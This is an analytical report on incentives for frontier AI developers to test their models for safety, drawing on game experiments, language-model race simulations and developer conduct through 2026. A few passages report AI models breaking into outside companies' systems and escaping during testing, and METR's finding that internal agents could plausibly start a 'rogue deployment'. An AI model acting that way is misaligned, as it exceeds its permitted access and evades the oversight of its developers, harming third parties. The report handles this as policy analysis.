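Models of self-interested players seem better at predicting which incentives work than at explaining how people decide. Dong, Zhang and Tao reach this conclusion for incentives from an institution. The models correctly predicted which incentives would raise contributions most, but individuals did not follow the models' strategies. On average, players did not react to the rewards and punishments they had received. Their self-interest and what the others were doing were enough to explain how their contributions changed.

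Experiments give some support to the advice to reward first and punish later. When Sefton and colleagues let players use both rewards and punishment, players at first spent 42% of their second-stage tokens on rewards and 8% on punishment. By the last round, these shares were 8% and 10%. Contributions were higher than with either tool alone. But the balance shifted mainly because players cut back on rewards, and none of them set out to switch from one tool to the other. Rand and colleagues found no similar benefit from adding punishment to rewards.

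The success of punishment in Fehr and Gächter's groups is harder to reconcile with the imitation models, in which punishment cannot start contributions when hardly anyone contributes. Some of their players were still contributing, and many were ready to cooperate if others did. The players also expected free riders to be punished. A credible announcement of future penalties may therefore help start contributions, as rewards do in the models.

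The results on rewards fit the models of player-run funds more closely. Sun and colleagues found that using only rewards was the best option when payouts were worth many times the fee, and that its advantage shrank when money was scarce. In the laboratory, rewards likewise lasted when a reward that cost the giver 4 units gave the recipient 12, and faded when one that cost 10 cents gave the recipient 10 cents.

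People are also less prone to second-order free riding than the models assume, at least when punishing costs little. Okada and colleagues cite an experiment by Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay in which people readily rewarded those who had rewarded contributors, but did not punish those who had failed to punish free riders. This suggests that rewards among players may be easier to sustain than fines.

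### From students to companies

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Fehr and Gächter's students earned an average of $34 in about two hours, including a show-up fee. A student can easily give up a few tokens out of anger, but a manager who gave up millions of dollars to punish a rival would have to explain the decision to the board and shareholders. The finding that people punish without any prospect of gain is therefore the least likely to carry over to companies. Rewards that benefit both sides need no such sacrifice, so they may carry over better.

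A company's decisions also come from several people, who may choose a representative tougher than themselves. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015), groups of 18 played as six "countries" of three people each. As the title indicates, extortionate strategies prevailed, meaning that players pushed others to cooperate while taking a larger share of the benefit. If companies behaved this way, the group might still reach its target, but the most careful developers would bear most of the cost.

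Players in the laboratory could also see exactly what everyone had contributed, and no one could fake a contribution the way a developer can by running a superficial safety test. The experiments therefore show how incentives work when contributions can be checked reliably.

Averages can also be too reassuring, because some groups do much worse than the rest. Eight of Fehr and Gächter's ten fixed groups ended close to full contribution under punishment, but the other two averaged only 13.5 and 10.5 tokens in the last round. Rand and colleagues' groups failed to reach full contribution about a quarter of the time when they had either rewards or punishment. There is only one group of frontier developers, so a policy that works in three out of four groups could still fail with them.

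Finally, these games were not races for first place. A contributor lost some money but did not lose customers to free riders, whereas a developer that pays for safety testing might lose customers to one that does not. Competition could also make punishment more harmful, because a company that can pay 1 to make a rival lose 3 gains an advantage whether the rival is careless or careful. The students who punished contributors to get ahead could gain only a few tokens, while a company could gain a large share of the market.

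## Race experiments with people and with language models

In two 2026 studies, players competed for first place in a version of the theoretical race game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play for money. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had language models play in groups of two to five. Neither study added a reward for safe play or a sanction for unsafe play, so both provide only indirect evidence about incentives.

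### How the race worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them. Each person acted as a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the other would choose. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned a higher immediate payoff.

| A player's payoff in one round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
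|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If companies tied, they split the prize.

Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of losing everything it had earned in the race. This risk applied only to players who won or tied, and it equalled the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% cap, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. A player who finished behind kept its round payoffs, no matter how often it had been unsafe.

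Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions cover 338 people and 2,888 decisions, from the second round onwards.

### The planned tests

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people played unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

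A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the higher cap could have reduced unsafe play by at most 5 to 8 percentage points.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap later, after noticing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in this version, at 64%. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions. The researchers ran the three versions at different times, so the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of people in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

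The payoffs help explain why raising the cap from 60% to 90% made so little difference. The next table gives a player's expected earnings over a whole race, assuming the rival never changes its behaviour.

| Player | Rival | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe in one round only | Always safe | 109 | 102 | 97 |
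| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Even with the 90% cap, a player whose rival is always unsafe earns slightly more by always being unsafe than by always being safe. If the rival is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize at little risk, and the higher cap lowers the player's earnings by only about 4 units. The higher cap is a serious threat mainly to winners who were unsafe most of the time.

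The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built after the experiment includes players who copy their rival's last move. According to Pham and colleagues, its main setting predicts 98% unsafe play with the 60% cap and 2% with the 90% cap, but people showed no such change. The model comes close to people's behaviour only if payoffs have almost no influence on whom players copy, so the fit is weak evidence for the model.

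### Responding to rivals and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the regression they had planned in advance, which accounted for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others overall, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

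The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant, and only in the version of the regression that accounted for a player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimated odds were slightly lower when they were further behind.

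The effect of being behind on a player's next choice may also be larger than it looks. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many of the most careless players, which could hide some of the effect. Pham and colleagues calculate that winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

The experiment did not measure fear directly, and players who were behind had another reason to be unsafe. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payoffs each round without risking one. A real company that came second could still face lawsuits over an unsafe model.

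Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these exploratory results isolates cause and effect, because each choice depends on what both players have already done. An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen players a head start or by having people play against a programmed rival.

### What this suggests about penalties

If companies react as these players did, a penalty that only raises a firm's own expected loss may work less well than hoped. Like a heavier fine, the higher cap raised the expected loss from carelessness, but it didn't slow down a careless rival or reassure anyone that the rival would be careful. A developer that sees a competitor skip its tests may still think it has to do the same. An evaluator who could confirm that both companies were testing would address that worry more directly, as would a sanction that took away the time a company gained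 by skipping tests.

But the experiment doesn't show that fines fail. The setback came only at the end, only to players who won or tied, and was unlikely for anyone who had played unsafe just once. A regulator could fine a company for its first untested release, whether or not the company later wins the market. The planned comparison was also between two high levels of risk. A developer that expects almost no consequences for skipping a test is probably closer to the 10% version, where people did play unsafe more often.

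Copying could make a good penalty more effective. If one company's unsafe release leads another company to do the same, a fine that prevents the first release may also prevent the second.

A setback in the race also hurt only the careless player, whereas a real accident could harm other companies and the public. Players could win at most a few pounds, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a board would weigh a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars.

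### Language models in the same race

A language model can reply with a valid move without following the game, so Pham and colleagues first tested whether a model understood the rules and could apply them. They collected 685 answers to 41 questions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated that state after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time.

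The model's play also changed with how the game was presented. Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers supplied the arithmetic for the current round, though the margins of error overlap. The audit covered only this model, which was not among the seven that Pham and colleagues compared with people, so it is unclear how well those seven followed the race.

The seven language models behaved very differently. The table shows how often each played unsafe in the first five rounds of two-player races. The last column shows how heavily a statistical model relied on the rival's previous move, one of its five inputs, to predict the next choice.

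| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last move barely predicted its choices. Claude Sonnet 5's choices tracked its rival's about as strongly as people's did, but it was unsafe less than half as often as people were. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time with the 10% cap and almost never with the 90% cap. Both companies in a race therefore made the same moves and looked as if they were copying each other, which makes the figure for how closely this model tracked its rival misleading.

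Because of these differences, the result of a policy test would depend heavily on the model used. A researcher who studied private risk with Claude Opus 5 alone would conclude that it works almost perfectly, while one who used only GPT-5-nano would conclude that it has little effect, since that model was unsafe 12% to 15% of the time under every cap.

The wording of the instructions can outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues gave some models descriptions of their company's executive that ranged from cautious to bold about taking risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

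The races with more than two players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and showed no steady effect of group size.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These results are too limited to contradict the theoretical finding that more competitors make voluntary safety harder. Each combination of model, group size and cap was tested in only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. Even when all five players in a group played safe, each lost 0.2 units per round, whereas two players who both played safe earned 1 unit each.

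One of the two models was unsafe more often when it was behind. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

### What simulated firms can show

Simulations with language models are cheap and easy to repeat, so researchers can use them to find confusing instructions or effects worth testing on people. They can also use them to study how particular models behave, which will matter more if companies let AI agents make decisions for them. But a model playing a company has no investors, customers or legal department. Its choices depend on its training and prompt, which may have little to do with the pressures on a real developer.

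A model may not act on its incentives even when it can identify them. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play a collective-risk game in groups of six. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Several correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk but kept contributing about the same amount. If such models all cooperated under a proposed reward scheme, their cooperation might not be a response to the reward.

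Models may also fail to adjust as a game goes on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models of six sizes from one family in a public-goods game. People usually contribute less over the rounds of this game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and the models still contributed in the final round. An industry simulated with language models could therefore look much more stable than a real one.

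Simulations are more convincing when they start from behaviour that researchers have measured. Huynh and colleagues took the payoffs from their games and calculated which models would spread if players copied higher earners. In a population of 30, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. In a population of just one group of six, the model that contributed least did best, and groups succeeded less often. This agrees with the theory that copying undermines contributions when all the players share one outcome.

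Larger simulations include more of the industry but require more assumptions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, customers, investors, journalists and a regulator that takes stronger action as incidents accumulate. Each company divides its budget among research, safety and product work. The researchers use the simulation to study benchmark design, not to compare rewards with sanctions, and they describe it as a way to generate hypotheses rather than predictions.

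Human players are also imperfect substitutes for real companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on several years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people play the leaders of AI companies and governments. The players, mostly American and European, were much more comfortable playing Western organisations than Chinese ones. It was unclear whether the more confident players were more accurate.

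### The missing experiment with incentives

No published race experiment appears to have tested rewards for safe play or sanctions for unsafe play. According to Teesside University, the project whose grant funded the human experiment planned to study both, along with safety agreements. The university lists the project, which began in May 2023, as still active.

The closest test with language models is *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o and Mistral Large played a developer, a regulator and a user. A strict regulator could fine an unsafe developer 1.5 units, three times the cost of being safe. But the game had only one developer, with no rival to beat, and the researchers varied the regulator's reward for catching unsafe development, not the size of the fine. The results also differed by model. In single-round games, letting users base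 their trust on the regulator's reputation increased trust with GPT-4o but reduced it with Mistral Large.

A better test would put people in groups of four to six, about the number of frontier developers. With groups of five, it could compare six versions of the race:

- no incentives beyond the private risk;
- a fixed pot of money shared among the players who were safe;
- a fine of the same total, shared among those who were unsafe;
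- rewards while fewer than three players are safe, and fines after that;
- a sanction that takes away the extra half step gained by an unsafe move;
- an agreement that players can sign before the race, with fines only for those who sign and then break it.

The last version would test Han and colleagues' theory, in which an agreement takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Comparing the fine with the lost half step would show whether players care more about money or their place in the race.

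The incentives would have to be large. Suppose the prize stays at 100, the cap is 60%, and the experimenter adjusts the round payoffs so that five safe players each earn 1 unit per round. If everyone is safe, each player gets a fifth of the prize. A player who is unsafe once while the others stay safe wins the whole prize and gains about 73 units on average, after allowing for the risk. A fine of 75 would outweigh this gain if a lone offender paid all of it. A reward pot of 75 would give five safe players only 15 each, so rewards alone would need a pot of about 365. Smaller rewards might still persuade the first few players to be safe, and the version that switches from rewards to fines would test whether that is enough.

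Some further changes would bring the game closer to safety testing. In half of the groups, a setback could hit all five players instead of only the careless one. The experimenter could also give a randomly chosen player in each group a head start, to test whether being behind causes unsafe play. Once the basic results were clear, players could be allowed to pass off a token test as a real one, with some chance of getting caught.

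Each group would count as one observation, because its members react to one another. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two versions would take about 40 groups per version, or 1,200 people across all six. This assumes that individual players vary as much as they did in the pairs and that choices within a group are moderately correlated (0.3). Fernández Domingos and Han paid each participant at most £7. At that rate, payments would total at most £8,400, though the larger rewards would add to this.

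## What AI developers have done and the incentives they face

The direct evidence about frontier developers is their own conduct, since nobody has run a controlled experiment on them. Since 2024 they have regularly tested new models before release and gradually given outside evaluators more access, although no law requires them to use outsiders. They have been much less willing to promise to stop if the tests go badly.

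### Promises and tests since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, among the signers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that each company promised to explain which risks it would consider intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below set thresholds.

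Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Careful behaviour can therefore spread among developers without fines or payments, although publishing a framework costs far less than delaying a model.

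In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they focused on models already available to the public, so this was not testing before release. That summer, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI had reportedly been comparing Claude with its own models in coding and writing as well as safety. Such comparisons give rivals a reason to be wary of joint testing, because a tester can learn things that help it compete.

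In 2026, four direct competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment by METR. METR studied their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. By May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had voluntary testing agreements with five companies, which *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

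A series of accidents then happened during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's broke into the systems of three companies. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that both developers had been running the models without some of the safeguards they use on public versions. In September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after another escape. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

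In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

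- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own. A company could keep its promise even with an undemanding evaluator.

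### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not make them acceptably safe. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, but turned several stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

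Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

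The company had other reasons too. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies were finished. Anthropic also found governments slow to act, and thought that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place.

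According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In the earlier example with a reward of 0.3, the payer had to detect more than 30% of token tests to make real testing worthwhile. If a real test also has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that costs 0.5 to fix, its expected cost doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the payer must detect more than 63%. Helping to pay for repairs could therefore encourage honest testing as much as helping to pay for tests.

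Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause. A 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. But many people had taken the promise as binding, so critics had grounds for feeling misled. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, and they came to see the new policy as more honest. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

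Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. This difference could decide the outcome of the five-firm game, where testing by three firms and testing by none are both stable, because no firm will start testing if each waits for the others. Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguards when it can do so at similar cost, which makes moving first less risky for the rival.

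The company later slowed down even though no promise required it to. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees were about to join the dozens already moved to this work. Amodei said a security incident was not the cause. A developer can therefore wait without a formal commitment, but outsiders can't rely on a delay that the company is free to cancel.

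### What outsiders may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both declared in September that evaluators should control their own findings, but disputes over access followed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, the two companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry information to rivals. One proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder for the same people to compare developers.

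Anthropic disputed part of this account, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers of access. At the lowest, where SecureBio started, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

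These terms are a clear improvement for METR, but it negotiated them privately, and most evaluators have less leverage. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Axios reports that testers may also have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests in the time they have.

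Even a good relationship between an evaluator and a developer can affect the evaluator's report. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact.

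### Rewards and punishments today

Developers now face several incentives that could affect testing, but few have a known size.

| Incentive | Known size | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation with recruits and customers | Unknown | What people believe about a firm's safety work |
| Government contracts | Unknown | A preference for tested models, where a buyer has one |
| Free outside testing | METR charges developers nothing | Giving METR access |
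| EU fines | Up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the EU's AI Act |
| Limits on access to the EU market | Potentially all EU sales of a model | A decision by the European Commission |
| Liability | Unknown | Harm for which a court holds the firm responsible |
| Bad publicity | Unknown | Public knowledge of an accident or a broken promise |

Reputation may matter most in hiring. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he claims that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this and suspects that some recruits mention the practice mainly to fit in. Still, a few hundred researchers can choose between employers, and their choices reward the companies they join, which rivals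 notice quickly.

There is less evidence about customers. Hatheway cites a survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of people were wary of AI. Wary customers might pay more for tested models, but the survey does not show that they do. Government contracts could be a stronger reward, as Brundage and colleagues proposed, if agencies bought only models that had passed a proper test.

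The EU's fines are the easiest punishment to measure. The 3% limit equals about 11 days of worldwide sales, and it exceeds €15 million for any company with annual sales above €500 million. A developer with annual sales of $5 billion would face a fine of up to $150 million. A 20-business-day evaluation usually takes four weeks, or about 7.7% of a year. Waiting that long would cost as much as the largest fine if it reduced the company's sales over those weeks by 39%. If the company put its chance of paying the full fine at 30%, a 12% loss of sales over those weeks would make skipping the test cheaper.

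Existing models keep selling while a new one is delayed, so a loss of 39% seems high. However, customers who leave during the delay may stay away for longer than four weeks. The fine also doesn't apply simply because a developer hired no outside evaluator, since the AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them, according to NPR. A ban from the European market could cost a developer much more than a fine, and could also take away the sales it gained by skipping tests.

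The best available statement on the cost of delay comes from Amodei. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and a four-week test about a third. Neither figure measures how much money the lead is worth, so it isn't possible to say whether present fines exceed the cost of delay.

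Bad publicity is a powerful punishment, but it can fall on developers that test thoroughly and disclose what they find. After OpenAI disclosed accidents during its tests, Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that it withdraw GPT-6 Astra if it could not guarantee safety, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). A developer that ran fewer tests, or kept quiet about them, would have disclosed less. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, has also opened an industry-wide investigation. Regulators who can inspect every developer could at least reduce the advantage of staying silent.

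### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic directly pays the consulting company Accenture, its first evaluator with employee-like access. The two already had a joint business group that sells Anthropic's AI tools to companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. An honest but damaging report could cost Accenture much more than its evaluation fee.

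METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. This makes it more independent and means donors cover costs that developers would otherwise have to pay. But METR still uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. In one report, it acknowledged that the free computing and its work with unreleased models gave it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

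Independently funded evaluators also have to compete with the developers' salaries. Barnes, who founded METR, has said that it needs staff who might otherwise work at the companies. Such people often have friends or former colleagues there. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials consider evaluators too close to the developers, though excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude many of the people with the relevant expertise.

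If all developers paid a levy and an independent body shared it among evaluators, this would remove the most direct conflict of interest. Evaluators would still depend on developers for access, and the levy would not give them a reason to look hard for dangers. Bova and colleagues therefore include a rule in their model that auditors who miss a danger must return their pay.

### Many causes and no comparison group

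The September promises are hard to attribute to any single incentive. They followed accidents, resignations by researchers, demands from Congress and calls within the industry for a slowdown. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have made outside evaluators more attractive, and the executives may also have become more worried about their own models.

With only a handful of firms, one unusual company can change the overall conclusion. The firms also watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and nobody can compare them with similar developers that faced no pressure. All the leading firms already do some testing, so their record is better evidence of how much access they will give and which promises they will keep than of whether they would test without any incentive.

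It is still fairly safe to conclude that developers will voluntarily accept outside testing when it is short or when they keep some control over it, and that they can delay their own work for several weeks. But at least one leading developer dropped a promise because it might have been the only one keeping it. That fits the models in which a firm's willingness to be careful depends on its rivals, though one case cannot show how large a reward or fine would have been needed to change the decision.

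A change that affected some developers before others would provide better evidence. If one government began to buy only tested models, for example, researchers could compare the developers that sell to it with those that don't, before and after the change. They would still have to account for other differences between the companies.

### Why competition law may get in the way

Rivals might find it easier to test if they agreed to wait for one another. But in the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

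Felstead thinks most safety collaborations would probably survive this scrutiny, but fear of a lawsuit could still prevent them. He suggests this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, though trade secrets could explain that choice just as well. At least one developer shares the legal concern, since Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on whether developers can collaborate on safety standards.

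The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Developers that share a method for testing a model's biological knowledge can each still release their models when they like. An agreement that nobody will release a model, or continue training, until all have passed a test limits the supply of a product, and courts are especially suspicious of such limits. But this kind of agreement would best protect a careful developer from losing customers while it waits.

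Felstead proposes that Congress extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act currently excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that follow a specific safety finding. He also proposes that Congress copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching competition law.

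The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by replacing the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Developers could also ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance. Such a review would be slower, but it might suit a group of five companies better than a broad exemption, which they could misuse to coordinate prices or keep out new competitors.

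### Proposals for stronger incentives

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees US securities brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Shared tests would make the developers' results easier to compare.

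An outside testing body's effect on incentives would depend on its powers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs, among other things, a requirement that developers fix what the testers find. A body that could only publish results would rely on developers' concern for their reputations. One that could also expel members could punish them, if customers or governments cared about membership. Elon Musk has suggested that US and Chinese companies test each other's models instead. That would need no new institution, but competitors would have a reason to exaggerate one another's faults.

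Amodei wants the government to do more. He had called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports, and on 30 November he set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the models.
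- Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build later ones.
- The government could block training or use if a model's abilities went past set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, at most a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. Safety work would be exempt. The gap makes sense because a legal rule would also slow the company's rivals. The wait applies to research on later models, not sales, so by itself it wouldn't give evaluators more time before release. It would limit how far a developer could get ahead through progress its rivals can't see.

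The plan adds to liability, and Amodei argues that a company that follows the rules should still be open to lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. That would keep a reason for companies to do more than the rules require, which matters because players in the laboratory tended to settle on the smallest contribution that avoided a fine.

Congress already has a narrower proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes its tiers of requirements. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have outsiders audit their compliance every year. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire licensed organisations for continuing assessments. These organisations would judge whether the framework was good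 enough and whether the company followed it. Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather the government review the most advanced models itself.

The White House prefers to let companies police themselves. One official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and are free to slow down if they consider the danger so serious. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. A voluntary system can also change quickly as tests improve. But the official's argument leaves out a company that would slow down only if its rivals did. Amodei responds that even one company going back on its word could endanger the public.

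Binding rules may not come soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs to advance in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development, so smaller measures, such as mandatory accident reporting, might pass sooner.

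### Incumbents and outsiders

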